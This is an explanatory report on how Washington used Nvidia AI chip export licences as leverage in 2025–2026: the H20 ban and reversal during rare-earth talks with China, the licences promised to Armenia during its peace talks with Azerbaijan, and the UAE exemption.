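# Nvidia chip access as a bargaining chip between the United States and China, 2025–2026

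## How an export licence becomes something to bargain with

The American company Nvidia designs the chips that run much of the world's artificial intelligence, and it needs the US government's permission to sell the advanced ones to China. In 2025 and 2026 Washington refused that permission, granted it and changed its terms while negotiating with Beijing over tariffs, minerals and aircraft orders. The evidence on whether it traded Nvidia chips for Chinese concessions differs from case to case. In 2025 US officials spoke of such a trade over one chip, the H20. But US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the two sides had not discussed chip controls at the presidents' summit in May 2026.

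In September 2026, The Next Web ran the headline *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips*. The deal was a preliminary peace agreement between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which US negotiators helped along by offering Armenia more chips. China had no part in it, so the headline is not evidence of a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

### How the controls work

An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled product to a named foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the list of controlled products and issues the licences. Most products on the list are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that whether a product needs a licence depends on why BIS controls it and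 where it is going. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, but US controls still apply to them because the controls cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content.

BIS judges AI chips mainly by how many calculations they complete per second and how much data moves on and off them per second, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. Since October 2022 the United States has barred China from buying chips that match or beat Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. BIS can also require a licence for a weaker chip, as it did with the H20 in 2025.

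For some exports, BIS reviews each licence application on its merits. For other exports it applies a "presumption of denial", which means that officials start from refusal; some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Moving a chip from one kind of review to the other can matter as much as any single licence.

By law the President decides, acting through the Commerce Secretary with advice from the Defense, State and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. In practice the process appears less orderly. In *Scoop*, a report for Axios, Caputo and Curi (2026) cite sources who said that President Trump had three times approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled them. Three people told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed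 staff to approve sales faster. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, a Chinese negotiator would have to consider that a promise from one office in Washington may not bind another.

Granting a licence costs the government nothing in its budget, because Nvidia supplies the goods and the buyer pays for them. The government can also change its licensing policy without a vote in Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not have to invite public comment before it issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule that moved one stronger chip, the H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The Next Web aptly calls a licence "closer to a visa than to a subsidy", since officials can grant, withhold, widen or delay it. Any harm is to national security, if the chips strengthen a rival.

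### Does the law allow a diplomatic price?

Congress set out the reasons for export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now part of Title 50 of the US Code, "War and National Defense". The government may restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or where necessary "to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". A longer list of purposes includes military superiority, human rights, the promotion of democracy and commitments under international agreements, but not trade concessions.

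There is a reasonable case that officials may make a licence depend on a diplomatic result. Persuading China to release rare earths is foreign policy by any ordinary meaning of the words. The licensing provisions of the same title of the U.S. Code forbid any fee in connection with an application, but Congress wrote no matching ban on diplomatic conditions.

The case against bargaining with licences starts from two limits in the Act. The government may use controls "only to the extent necessary", and it may use its authority only to further "all of the objectives" that Congress listed, including security. Suppose BIS refuses to license a chip because it would help the Chinese military, then approves it after Beijing orders soybeans. The purchase doesn't change what the chip can do, so either the refusal was unnecessary or the approval is unsafe, and either would be hard to reconcile with the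 Act.

The foreign-policy purpose is broad enough that the government could defend a diplomatic condition on a licence, but the question is unsettled. According to The Next Web, the Commerce Department has not said publicly whether a licence can depend on a diplomatic outcome. Courts may never rule on the question. The Congressional Research Service found no judicial rulings on the related issue of charging for licences, and was unsure who would have the right to sue. Chip companies would have little reason to challenge either a charge or a diplomatic condition, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences altogether. One bill, H.R. 6875, would require Congress to approve certain chip licences for China, taking those decisions away from the executive.

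### The H20, the H200 and Blackwell

Nvidia has redesigned its products for China several times to stay within US limits. After BIS restricted the A100 and its successor, the H100, in 2022, Nvidia sold versions with slower links between chips. BIS restricted those in 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20, a "Hopper" generation chip like the H100 but with far less processing power. The H200 is a full-strength Hopper chip with better memory than the H100. The next generation is Blackwell, and its top model is the B300. Nvidia planned a less powerful version of the B300 for China, called the B30A.

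The official processing score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368.

| Chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Position for China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Needs a licence; case-by-case review |
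| H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 | Needs a licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B30A (Blackwell) | about 30,000 | about 4.0 | Barred from direct export; Trump declined to allow it in 2025 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | about 60,000 | about 8.0 | Barred from direct export |

*How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a Reuters comparison, gives the H200's score. The scores for the H20 and B300 follow from the speeds in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* and TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China*. The B30A has roughly half the performance of a B300.

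The H200 has between six and seven times the processing power of the H20, and processing power matters most for training a model. The two chips have similar memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a finished model can answer users' questions. The H20 is therefore weak for training but respectable for running models. Comparisons between the H200 and Blackwell can mislead because Blackwell's scores count 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot do directly. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that AI companies still mostly worked with 8-bit numbers. In 8-bit arithmetic, a leading Blackwell chip performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second and a Hopper chip 1,979 trillion. They estimated that a Chinese laboratory could match an American training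 cluster by using H200s and paying about 50% more.

### What each side wants

China wants the chips because its own industry cannot make enough good ones. The best Chinese chip in late 2025, Huawei's Ascend 910C, had a processing score of 12,032, and Khan and colleagues expected no Huawei equal to the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Quantity is the larger problem. US and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit Chinese output, and McGuire calculated that even on very generous assumptions Huawei would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% as much in 2026. Both papers argue for keeping the controls, and both rely on forecasts made in December 2025. But DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has itself named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

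Chinese companies can also get that power without licensed purchases, so Beijing should be willing to concede less for them. One way is to rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. New US rules in November 2026 targeted both rentals and smuggling, and a licence will become more valuable if enforcement works.

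China can bargain with critical minerals, which factories need for chips, magnets and weapons and which few other countries produce in quantity. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, and it controls mineral exports with its own licences and bans. In December 2024 it barred sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for chip curbs, then suspended the ban under the trade truce of autumn 2025.

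China can also buy American soybeans, other farm goods and aircraft, which pleases American farmers and Boeing. In November 2026 a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, Boeing's biggest order from a Chinese airline since 2017. The order partly fulfilled a pledge from the May summit.

China can also bargain with access to its market, including the market for the chips themselves. A US licence lets Nvidia sell chips to China, but Beijing can still stop Chinese companies from buying them. Chinese regulators imposed supply conditions on Nvidia in a 2020 antitrust review, and in September 2025 they announced that the company had broken them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) treats that announcement as a way of pressing Nvidia for more advanced chips. McGuire likewise thinks China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly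 a negotiating tactic". McGuire infers this from how badly China needs computing power, but a wish to protect Huawei's sales would also explain the refusal.

### Telling a trade from a gesture or a sale

Linkage means making a concession on one matter depend on a concession on another. Former US officials have objected to its use in this case, pointing out that Washington used to reject Chinese attempts to negotiate over security controls in return for trade terms. By 2025 Washington was less strict. That July, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS withdrew a licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. This comes close to an explicit exchange, in which both governments understand that one step is taken in return for the other.

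In a goodwill gesture, one government does something the other will like, perhaps to keep talks going, and hopes for a good response without agreeing on anything in return. From outside, this can look like a concealed exchange because the timing is the same. In November 2026 Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a strong supporter of selling chips to China. Within days Beijing extended its pause on the mineral ban and the Boeing order came through. The Straits Times found no evidence of a connection, and China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return.

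The United States can also allow a sale in exchange for money, which requires no concession from China. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50% of the proceeds from H200 sales to China. Huang offered 15% and they settled on 25%. That bargain was between a president and an American company. It may still have pleased Beijing, and one approval can be both a source of revenue and a gesture, but the revenue alone is not evidence of Chinese concessions.

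Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Did officials link the chips to a concession on the record?
2. What did the other side give?
3. Did the chips arrive?
4. Could Washington withdraw the access afterwards?

On-the-record statements are better evidence of a trade than timing, though officials have reasons to shade them. A government may boast of a trade to show that it got something, or deny one to avoid the charge of selling national security. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the H200 rule, Kessler said in the bureau's release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That reason is commercial and strategic, and it does not involve a Chinese promise.

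A concession counts only if the other side would not have done the same thing anyway. If an airline already needed new aircraft, ordering them is a smaller concession than the size of the order suggests.

Delivery should be considered separately because an announcement, a licence and a shipment can be months apart, and any of them can fail. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Three weeks later, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report.

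BIS can refuse the next application or revoke a licence before the goods leave, but it cannot recall a chip from a Chinese data centre. Nvidia says it cannot switch one off remotely, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Washington can therefore withhold only future shipments. China's hold over minerals is limited in much the same way, but factories use gallium up and have to keep buying it, while recent generations of AI chips have stayed in use for training leading models for about four years.

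## The chips promised to Armenia during peace talks

On 4 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that US negotiators had offered Armenia wider access to Nvidia chips to help secure a preliminary peace agreement with Azerbaijan. The reporter, Robbie Whelan, relied on people involved in the talks. His story was the source for The Next Web's headline about the US having "paid" for peace.

US officials call the practice "chip diplomacy", and the Journal considered Armenia one of the most striking examples so far. According to the Armenpress article *Pashinyan has clear public mandate to establish peace with Azerbaijan*, which summarised the Journal's report, Washington had offered technology to other countries to win economic agreements, but in Armenia it also used the offer to support a peace process.

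Armenia and Azerbaijan had been in conflict for more than three decades over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan with a largely Armenian population. Azerbaijan seized all of it in 2023 and forced out about 100,000 ethnic Armenians. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, would lose support at home by agreeing to any settlement after that defeat. According to JAMnews' *Armenia is building AI factory with Nvidia chips*, US officials thought he needed tangible economic gains to offset that loss of support.

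### From a data-centre plan to two licences

Firebird, an AI cloud company based in San Francisco and Yerevan, announced the data centre in June 2025, before the peace agreement, as a $500 million partnership with the Armenian government. Armenpress' *Firebird announces major strategic collaboration with Armenia, NVIDIA in AI* describes a plan to start with thousands of Blackwell chips in 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Kristina Kvien, then the US ambassador, made statements supporting the project. Firebird applied for a licence to bring in about 6,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.

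That same month, the team of President Trump's special envoy, Steve Witkoff, wrote a plan for the peace process. According to Armenpress, the plan included closer economic ties with Armenia, support for its technology sector and export licences for Firebird. Kvien also met Commerce Department officials to ask whether they could authorise the sale, Ostiller reports in *US Promised Armenia Nvidia Chips as Part of Azerbaijan Peace Deal*.

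On 8 August 2025 Trump hosted Pashinyan and Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, at the White House. The leaders signed a declaration, and their foreign ministers initialled a 17-point draft treaty. Initialling settled the treaty's wording but did not bring it into force. An analysis from that month, *Armenia and Azerbaijan Agree on Next Steps at White House Summit*, forecast that a final agreement would take at least a year.

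Trump and Pashinyan also signed three memoranda that day, one of them on AI and semiconductors. Hetq's *Texts of Three MOUs Signed by Armenia and the U.S* reproduces it in full. The two governments agreed to work towards the conditions needed to "elevate Armenia's assessed status" under US export controls, and to cooperate to prevent the diversion of AI resources. The memorandum contains no chip quantities and no reference to Nvidia, Firebird or Azerbaijan, and it creates no legal rights or obligations.

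Both licences followed the summit. Firebird announced the first on 19 November 2025 in a statement, *Firebird, Inc. Secures U.S. Export License* (2025). The company thanked Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS, and noted that the licence came after the memorandum. The second came in February 2026, when Vice President JD Vance visited Yerevan. It covered 41,000 more processors, called GB300s, according to Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which China still cannot buy directly. Pashinyan said at the time that the August memorandum would bring the project to life.

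Firebird opened the first part of the data centre at Hrazdan, north of Yerevan, on 8 August 2026, exactly a year after the summit.

### How many chips, and at what cost

Accounts of the case usually cite 70,000 processors and $5 billion. The Next Web acknowledged taking both figures from other outlets' coverage of the Journal's reporting. Both figures have better sources, but neither shows what Armenia had received by the time of the opening.

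| Stage | Nvidia processors | Position at the August 2026 opening |
|---|---|---|
| First licence, November 2025 | about 6,000 | 6,144 installed |
| Second licence, February 2026 | 41,000 | Licensed for the second phase |
| Firebird's plan for the end of 2027 | more than 70,000 in total | Planned |
| Armenian target for the end of 2027 | more than 100,000 in total | Planned |

Constantin (2026), in *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical*, gives the number installed, and JAMnews gives the Armenian target. Firebird plans to reach 70,000 GPUs by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. Armenpress reported the figure as 70,000 "servers", which would mean far more chips because one server holds several.

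The chips running at the opening were less than a tenth of the planned 70,000. Firebird's two announced licences cover about 47,000 chips, about 23,000 fewer than planned. The 70,000 figure is also not a reliable measure of the offer made in 2025, since Firebird was still planning for about 50,000 in February 2026 and nobody has published a number that US negotiators put to Armenia during the talks.

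The project's estimated cost has also risen. Firebird estimated $4 billion in February. In August, Xinhua's *Flagship AI factory opens in Armenia* (2026) put the total for both phases at $5 billion. By September, Firebird expected to spend $7–8 billion on the second phase alone, according to Telecompaper's *Firebird raises investment estimate for 2nd phase of Armenia AI project*.

Firebird has reserved 20% of the computing capacity for Armenian users and will sell the rest to foreign companies such as the American AI firm Perplexity, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026). Much of the value for Armenia therefore lies in the investment and in the sign of American favour.

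### Who linked the chips to peace

Rev Lebaredian, an Nvidia vice president of Armenian descent, told the Journal that "for this administration, chip diplomacy is front and center". He called the company's presence and investment in Armenia "a big factor in creating the conditions by which peace can unfold". Nvidia sells the chips and intends to invest in Firebird, so Lebaredian has a commercial reason to present the project as good for peace. The Next Web treats his remarks as confirmation that Washington used chips to bargain. The first remark supports that reading, but the second is about Nvidia's presence in the country, and Lebaredian did not say that a licence depended on Armenia's agreement.

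Senator Steve Daines, a Republican who has made several official trips to the region, called Firebird "the most tangible thing" that Pashinyan could present to Armenians as a result of peace, and said getting the chips was "a crucial political win". This fits the reasoning that JAMnews attributes to US officials. Daines's remarks explain how the chips helped Pashinyan defend the agreement at home, but not whether he would have agreed without them.

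Kvien, the former ambassador, was closer to the talks and had lobbied for the licence herself. She told the Wall Street Journal that the Nvidia component was very important, according to Aravot's *Wall Street Journal. ԱՄՆ-ն Nvidia-ի առաջատար AI չիպերի հասանելիության խոստումն օգտագործել է* (2026).

The Armenian government describes the chips as a result of peace. Pashinyan's spokesperson, Melania Harutyunyan, told the Journal that the August 2025 memoranda were "important peace dividends" and that Pashinyan already had a clear mandate from voters to make peace. In *Armenia as a Global AI Hub*, Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry credits the document signed in Washington with helping Firebird's investors to move quickly. An elected government has a motive to say this, since opponents could accuse it of giving up national claims for a data centre. Azerbaijan's government also denies that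 it needed an economic incentive. Hikmet Hajiyev, an aide to Aliyev, said, "We won the war and also wanted to achieve peace."

The Witkoff team's document is stronger evidence than any of these remarks. It dates from two months before the summit, so hindsight cannot have shaped it, and it was a planning paper rather than a statement to the press. It shows that the American side meant to use licences as an inducement, but not that Pashinyan asked for them as a condition or that the Commerce Department would have refused Firebird a licence if the talks had failed.

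### What came back, and what is still unpublished

In return, Washington got an initialled text and a declaration. Armenia also agreed to work with the US on the Trump Route for International Peace and Prosperity, a planned corridor across Armenian territory to Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan cut off from the rest. The treaty was still unsigned in September 2026. Azerbaijan first wants Armenia to remove what Azerbaijan regards as territorial claims from the Armenian constitution. That would take a referendum, which Armenia expects to hold in 2027, according to Sardarabad's *La "diplomacia de los chips"*. The corridor had not opened either, but Armenia and Azerbaijan had begun to trade with each other.

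The Next Web wrote that no public account explains what Azerbaijan received. JAMnews has since supplied a fairly detailed one:

- Trump suspended Section 907, a US law that restricts direct aid to Azerbaijan, on the day of the summit. Only Congress can repeal it.
- The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe closed the Minsk Process, its long-running mediation over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan had demanded this for years, and Armenia joined it in making the request.
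- Vance and Aliyev's government concluded a strategic partnership charter in February 2026. It covers defence supplies, energy and AI data centres, but names no companies, sums or quantities of equipment.

Most of this is political recognition or a promise of later cooperation. Azerbaijan received nothing comparable to Firebird's licences, and it is not known whether its negotiators asked for chips.

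Neither government has published the terms of the two licences for Armenia, including any conditions on who may use the chips, or explained what would happen to the licences if the treaty were never signed. In May 2026, Armenia's Foreign Ministry (2026) published a US–Armenian text that credits the summit with establishing peace and, in a separate point, welcomes the AI memorandum. Nothing else in the published diplomatic record links the peace and the memorandum more closely.

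### Did the United States pay?

There is a reasonable case for The Next Web's word "paid". US negotiators offered the licences before the agreement and the government issued them after it, as with a reward for doing what was asked. The number of chips also rose from the roughly 6,000 Firebird first requested to about 47,000.

The United States only gave permission to buy the chips. JAMnews points out that Firebird's investors are financing them.

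It is also unclear how much the permission depended on the agreement. Firebird had Nvidia's backing and the ambassador's support before the summit, so BIS might well have approved the first 6,000 chips anyway. At the time, the administration was approving large exports to countries that did not have to settle a war in return. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reported that Washington cleared AI chip sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia a day before news of Firebird's licence. The extra 41,000 chips are the part of the package most likely to have been a reward, but the evidence for that is mostly their timing.

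Firebird signed a $10 billion agreement with Kazakhstan in June 2026. The Next Web sees the deal as part of a wider pattern and suggests that the company has become an instrument of American diplomacy. Firebird's co-founder Alexander Yesayan says the company is concentrating on "frontier markets", a commercial explanation that is compatible with The Next Web's.

Armenia and Azerbaijan had strong reasons of their own to settle, which is the biggest problem with describing the chips as payment for peace. A month before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited Russia's loss of influence in the region after it launched its war in Ukraine, and the transport routes that peace would open between Europe and Central Asia. The Bulwark's *Who Deserves Credit for the Armenia–Azerbaijan Peace Deal?* went further and concluded that the United States had had "remarkably little influence, but a great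 deal of luck". That probably understates the American role, since the article was published before the Journal reported on the chips. Even so, Azerbaijan had already won the war, and Armenia could no longer count on Russian protection.

US negotiators used chip licences as an inducement, and the licences made the agreement easier for Pashinyan to defend. But nobody has shown that Armenia would have refused to initial the treaty without them.

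### Could Washington take the access back?

The United States and the UAE reached a technology cooperation deal in May 2025. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), that lets the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the related company Core42 receive advanced chips without individual licences. To justify the rule, BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its export controls and its investment in the American economy, which BIS valued at more than $1 trillion.

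The exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless the two companies have become American by then or win a new approval. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that G42 was considering selling a majority stake to American companies for this reason. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics fear G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. American ownership might reduce that risk and would also give American investors control of a major foreign AI company.

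Automatic expiry puts the burden on G42, because its access ends if BIS does nothing. The published record contains no expiry date for Armenia, so as far as outsiders can tell, Washington would have to act to stop the chips. The memorandum is not binding, and either side can end cooperation under it with 60 days' notice. BIS could also block the chips that have not yet shipped. It would struggle to recover the 6,144 processors already at Hrazdan, though its rules still govern their re-export or transfer to another user. At the opening, more than nine-tenths of the planned chips had yet to be installed, which left the United States with most of its leverage.

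Using that leverage would be awkward because Firebird is an American company, Nvidia plans to own part of it, and its customers include other American firms. It would also put pressure only on Armenia, even if the treaty stalled because Azerbaijan would not sign.

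## The H20 ban and its reversal in 2025

The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. Between those dates the two governments negotiated over tariffs and rare earths, and US officials later described the chip as part of the bargain. China's gain is harder to assess than Armenia's, because Washington offered Armenia chips it had never had, while Chinese companies had bought the H20 without a licence until that spring.

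### Two sets of restrictions in April

On 4 April, before the H20 ban, China's Ministry of Commerce put export controls on seven rare earth elements in response to President Trump's tariffs, according to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. American factories depend on China for these metals and for the strong magnets that contain them.

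Five days later the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The official reason, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, was that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia couldn't get round it with a small redesign, as it had with earlier limits. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

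People outside the trade talks had already argued for the restriction on security grounds. In January John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, had warned the administration about the H20. The Institute for Progress argued that the Chinese company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of existing rules on supercomputers, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. So the April decision had a plausible purpose besides bargaining, even though it came during a tariff war.

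Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for expected losses on H20s it had already made or committed to buy, not counting lost sales. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported that the actual charge was $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

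### Denials during the Geneva and London talks

By the time negotiators met in Geneva in May, US tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. The two sides agreed to a 90-day tariff truce, and the deal was also supposed to restore American companies' access to rare earths. China then delayed the rare earth export licences. According to CSIS, some American manufacturers began shutting down for lack of supplies. Trump accused Beijing of breaking the deal. In late May BIS restricted exports of jet engines and other technologies to China.

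A second round of talks opened in London on 9 June. That morning Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Washington wanted China to promise to release rare earths "in volume" and would immediately ease some export controls in return. Those could include controls on certain semiconductors, but Hassett ruled out the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", a category that included the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025). Hassett said easing controls on such chips "would be a new thing".

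The talks ended after two days with a framework, according to *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute* (Lawless and Moritsugu, 2025). On 11 June Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a report that Washington was considering trading chips for minerals. Bessent answered that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", according to *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). When Van Hollen asked about plans to give China more advanced chip technology, Bessent replied that the administration had "done just the opposite" and cited its restriction of the H20.

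Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee the next day. Representative Gregory Meeks asked whether Kessler had approved any export controls to strengthen the administration's position in trade talks. Kessler answered that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy interests. Meeks took this as a firm denial, although "foreign policy interests" is broad enough to include leverage over rare earths.

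The Associated Press reported that by 27 June the United States and China had signed an agreement that would make it easier for American firms to obtain rare earths and magnets (Kurtenbach and Weissert, 2025).

### What Bessent and Lutnick said in July

Nvidia announced on 14 July that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it of licences. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days earlier.

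Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to rare earths the next day. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online. He said on CNBC that the magnets deal included a promise to Beijing: "we told them that we would start to resell them", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025).

Bessent was vaguer. He told Bloomberg TV, also on 15 July, that "you might say" the H20 control was "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". When the interviewer asked whether the deal was a quid pro quo, he called it "all part of a mosaic" and added, "They had things we wanted. We have things they wanted." Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) records both answers. The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, likewise called the decision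 part of "the overall trade negotiation".

On 23 July Lutnick said that Washington had offered to remove the controls on the H20 if China eased its restrictions on magnets. But he also said Trump had decided that "if things are going well with China, that they can buy them" (Export Compliance Daily, *Lutnick*, 2025). The second remark describes a reward for good relations in general, which is a much looser arrangement than trading chips for magnets.

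These statements are hard to reconcile with those from June, when Bessent cited the H20 restriction to senators as evidence that Washington was not trading chips. Five weeks later he called the same restriction a negotiating chip. Perhaps US negotiators gave a private assurance in London that officials were unwilling to admit to Congress. Or the administration may have decided to reverse the restriction later and then presented the decision as part of the London deal, which made an unpopular reversal look like a concession made in return for something useful.

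Officials also gave reasons unrelated to magnets. Bessent said the H20 could be sold if Huawei already had an equivalent chip, and suggested that it did. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to TechCentral, and thought the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build "so they keep buying our chips". The New York Times reported that Trump had made the decision by the end of an hour-long meeting with Huang. If so, he was still undecided a month after the London talks, and any earlier promise to Beijing was at best provisional.

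### China's version

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 18 July, in a statement that the newsletter Pekingnology translated in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). The ministry said that China was approving qualifying export applications under the London framework, and that in early July the United States had lifted the restrictions the two sides had discussed in London. It then said that Washington had "taken the initiative" to announce the H20 sales, thereby treating the chip as separate from the deal.

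Beijing had reason to describe the H20 reversal as a voluntary American step, since China would then owe nothing in return and could keep asking for more. The same statement urged Washington to remove other technology restrictions and complained about May guidance from the US against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

Still, the sequence fits China's version better than Lutnick's. Hassett excluded the H20 on the day the talks opened, and Bessent denied a chips deal as they closed. In early July, Washington lifted several restrictions, including one on chip-design software that BIS had imposed during the rare-earths dispute. The H20 announcement came later, after a meeting with Nvidia's chief executive. Washington could still have made a promise in London and kept it a few weeks late. Lutnick, one of the three US negotiators there, said plainly that it had made one.

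The answer to the first of the four questions is therefore a qualified yes. Two cabinet members said on the record that the chips were linked to a Chinese concession, but they said so after the event, and China disagreed.

### Did lifting the ban count as a concession?

Lifting the H20 restriction gave Chinese companies something of value compared with June, when they could not buy the chip and the restriction had no end date, but nothing new compared with March, before the restriction. China's offer had the same weakness, because the rare-earth controls it agreed to ease were only two months old at the time of the London talks.

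| | Before April 2025 | June 2025 | Late August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales to China | No licence needed | Licence needed; sales stopped | Licence needed; a few customers had one; Washington expected 15% of revenue |
| The seven rare earths for US buyers | April controls not yet in force | Licence needed; approvals slow | Licence needed; China had agreed to approve qualifying exports |

By late August neither side had fully returned to its March position. Nvidia now needed a licence for each Chinese customer, and American manufacturers still depended on Chinese officials for their own licences. On 22 July, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) were still asking Kessler how BIS tracked delays in China's approvals.

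How much the United States gave up by lifting the control also depends on why officials imposed it. If they restricted the H20 because it would help Chinese supercomputers, lifting the restriction sacrificed some security, even though China only recovered what it had lost. If they restricted it to have something to trade, the United States gave up little, but the official explanation in April was misleading, and other governments would have reason to doubt the next security justification from BIS.

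Krishnamoorthi and Meeks made this argument in a 27 July letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They wrote that either the administration was letting China buy some of the most advanced AI chips on the market, or it had restricted a major American company to gain leverage in tariff talks. They also argued that the July statements contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony. They treated Bessent's claim about an equivalent chip as further evidence that officials had misled Congress, either in April or in July, though Bessent could have answered that Huawei had caught up since April.

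Whether Huawei had a chip equivalent to the H20, as Bessent claimed, depends on the measure used. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about five times the H20's official processing score, but that score leaves out memory bandwidth, the H20's main strength. In a letter of 18 July, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told Lutnick that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese companies could then produce. A larger advantage over Chinese chips would make the H20 a more valuable offer to China, but it would also strengthen the security objection to selling it.

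Washington might have lifted the ban anyway. Nvidia was losing billions of dollars and lobbying hard, and both Bessent and Lutnick believed that American sales would hold Huawei back. If these were its reasons, Washington gave up little by also describing the decision as a favour to Beijing.

The H20 decision is best described as the lifting of a recent restriction, a step Washington may have promised in London. China approved rare-earth exports in the same round of talks, but there is no sign that it gave anything more in return for the H20.

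Both governments could learn from this to impose new restrictions before a negotiation so that they can get credit for lifting them. Washington had also been asking allies to limit their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, worried that allies would wonder why they should impose such limits when the United States was "prepared to trade them away".

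### The 15% share

On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, would pay the same share on its MI308 chip, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). Bessent said the idea was Trump's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025).

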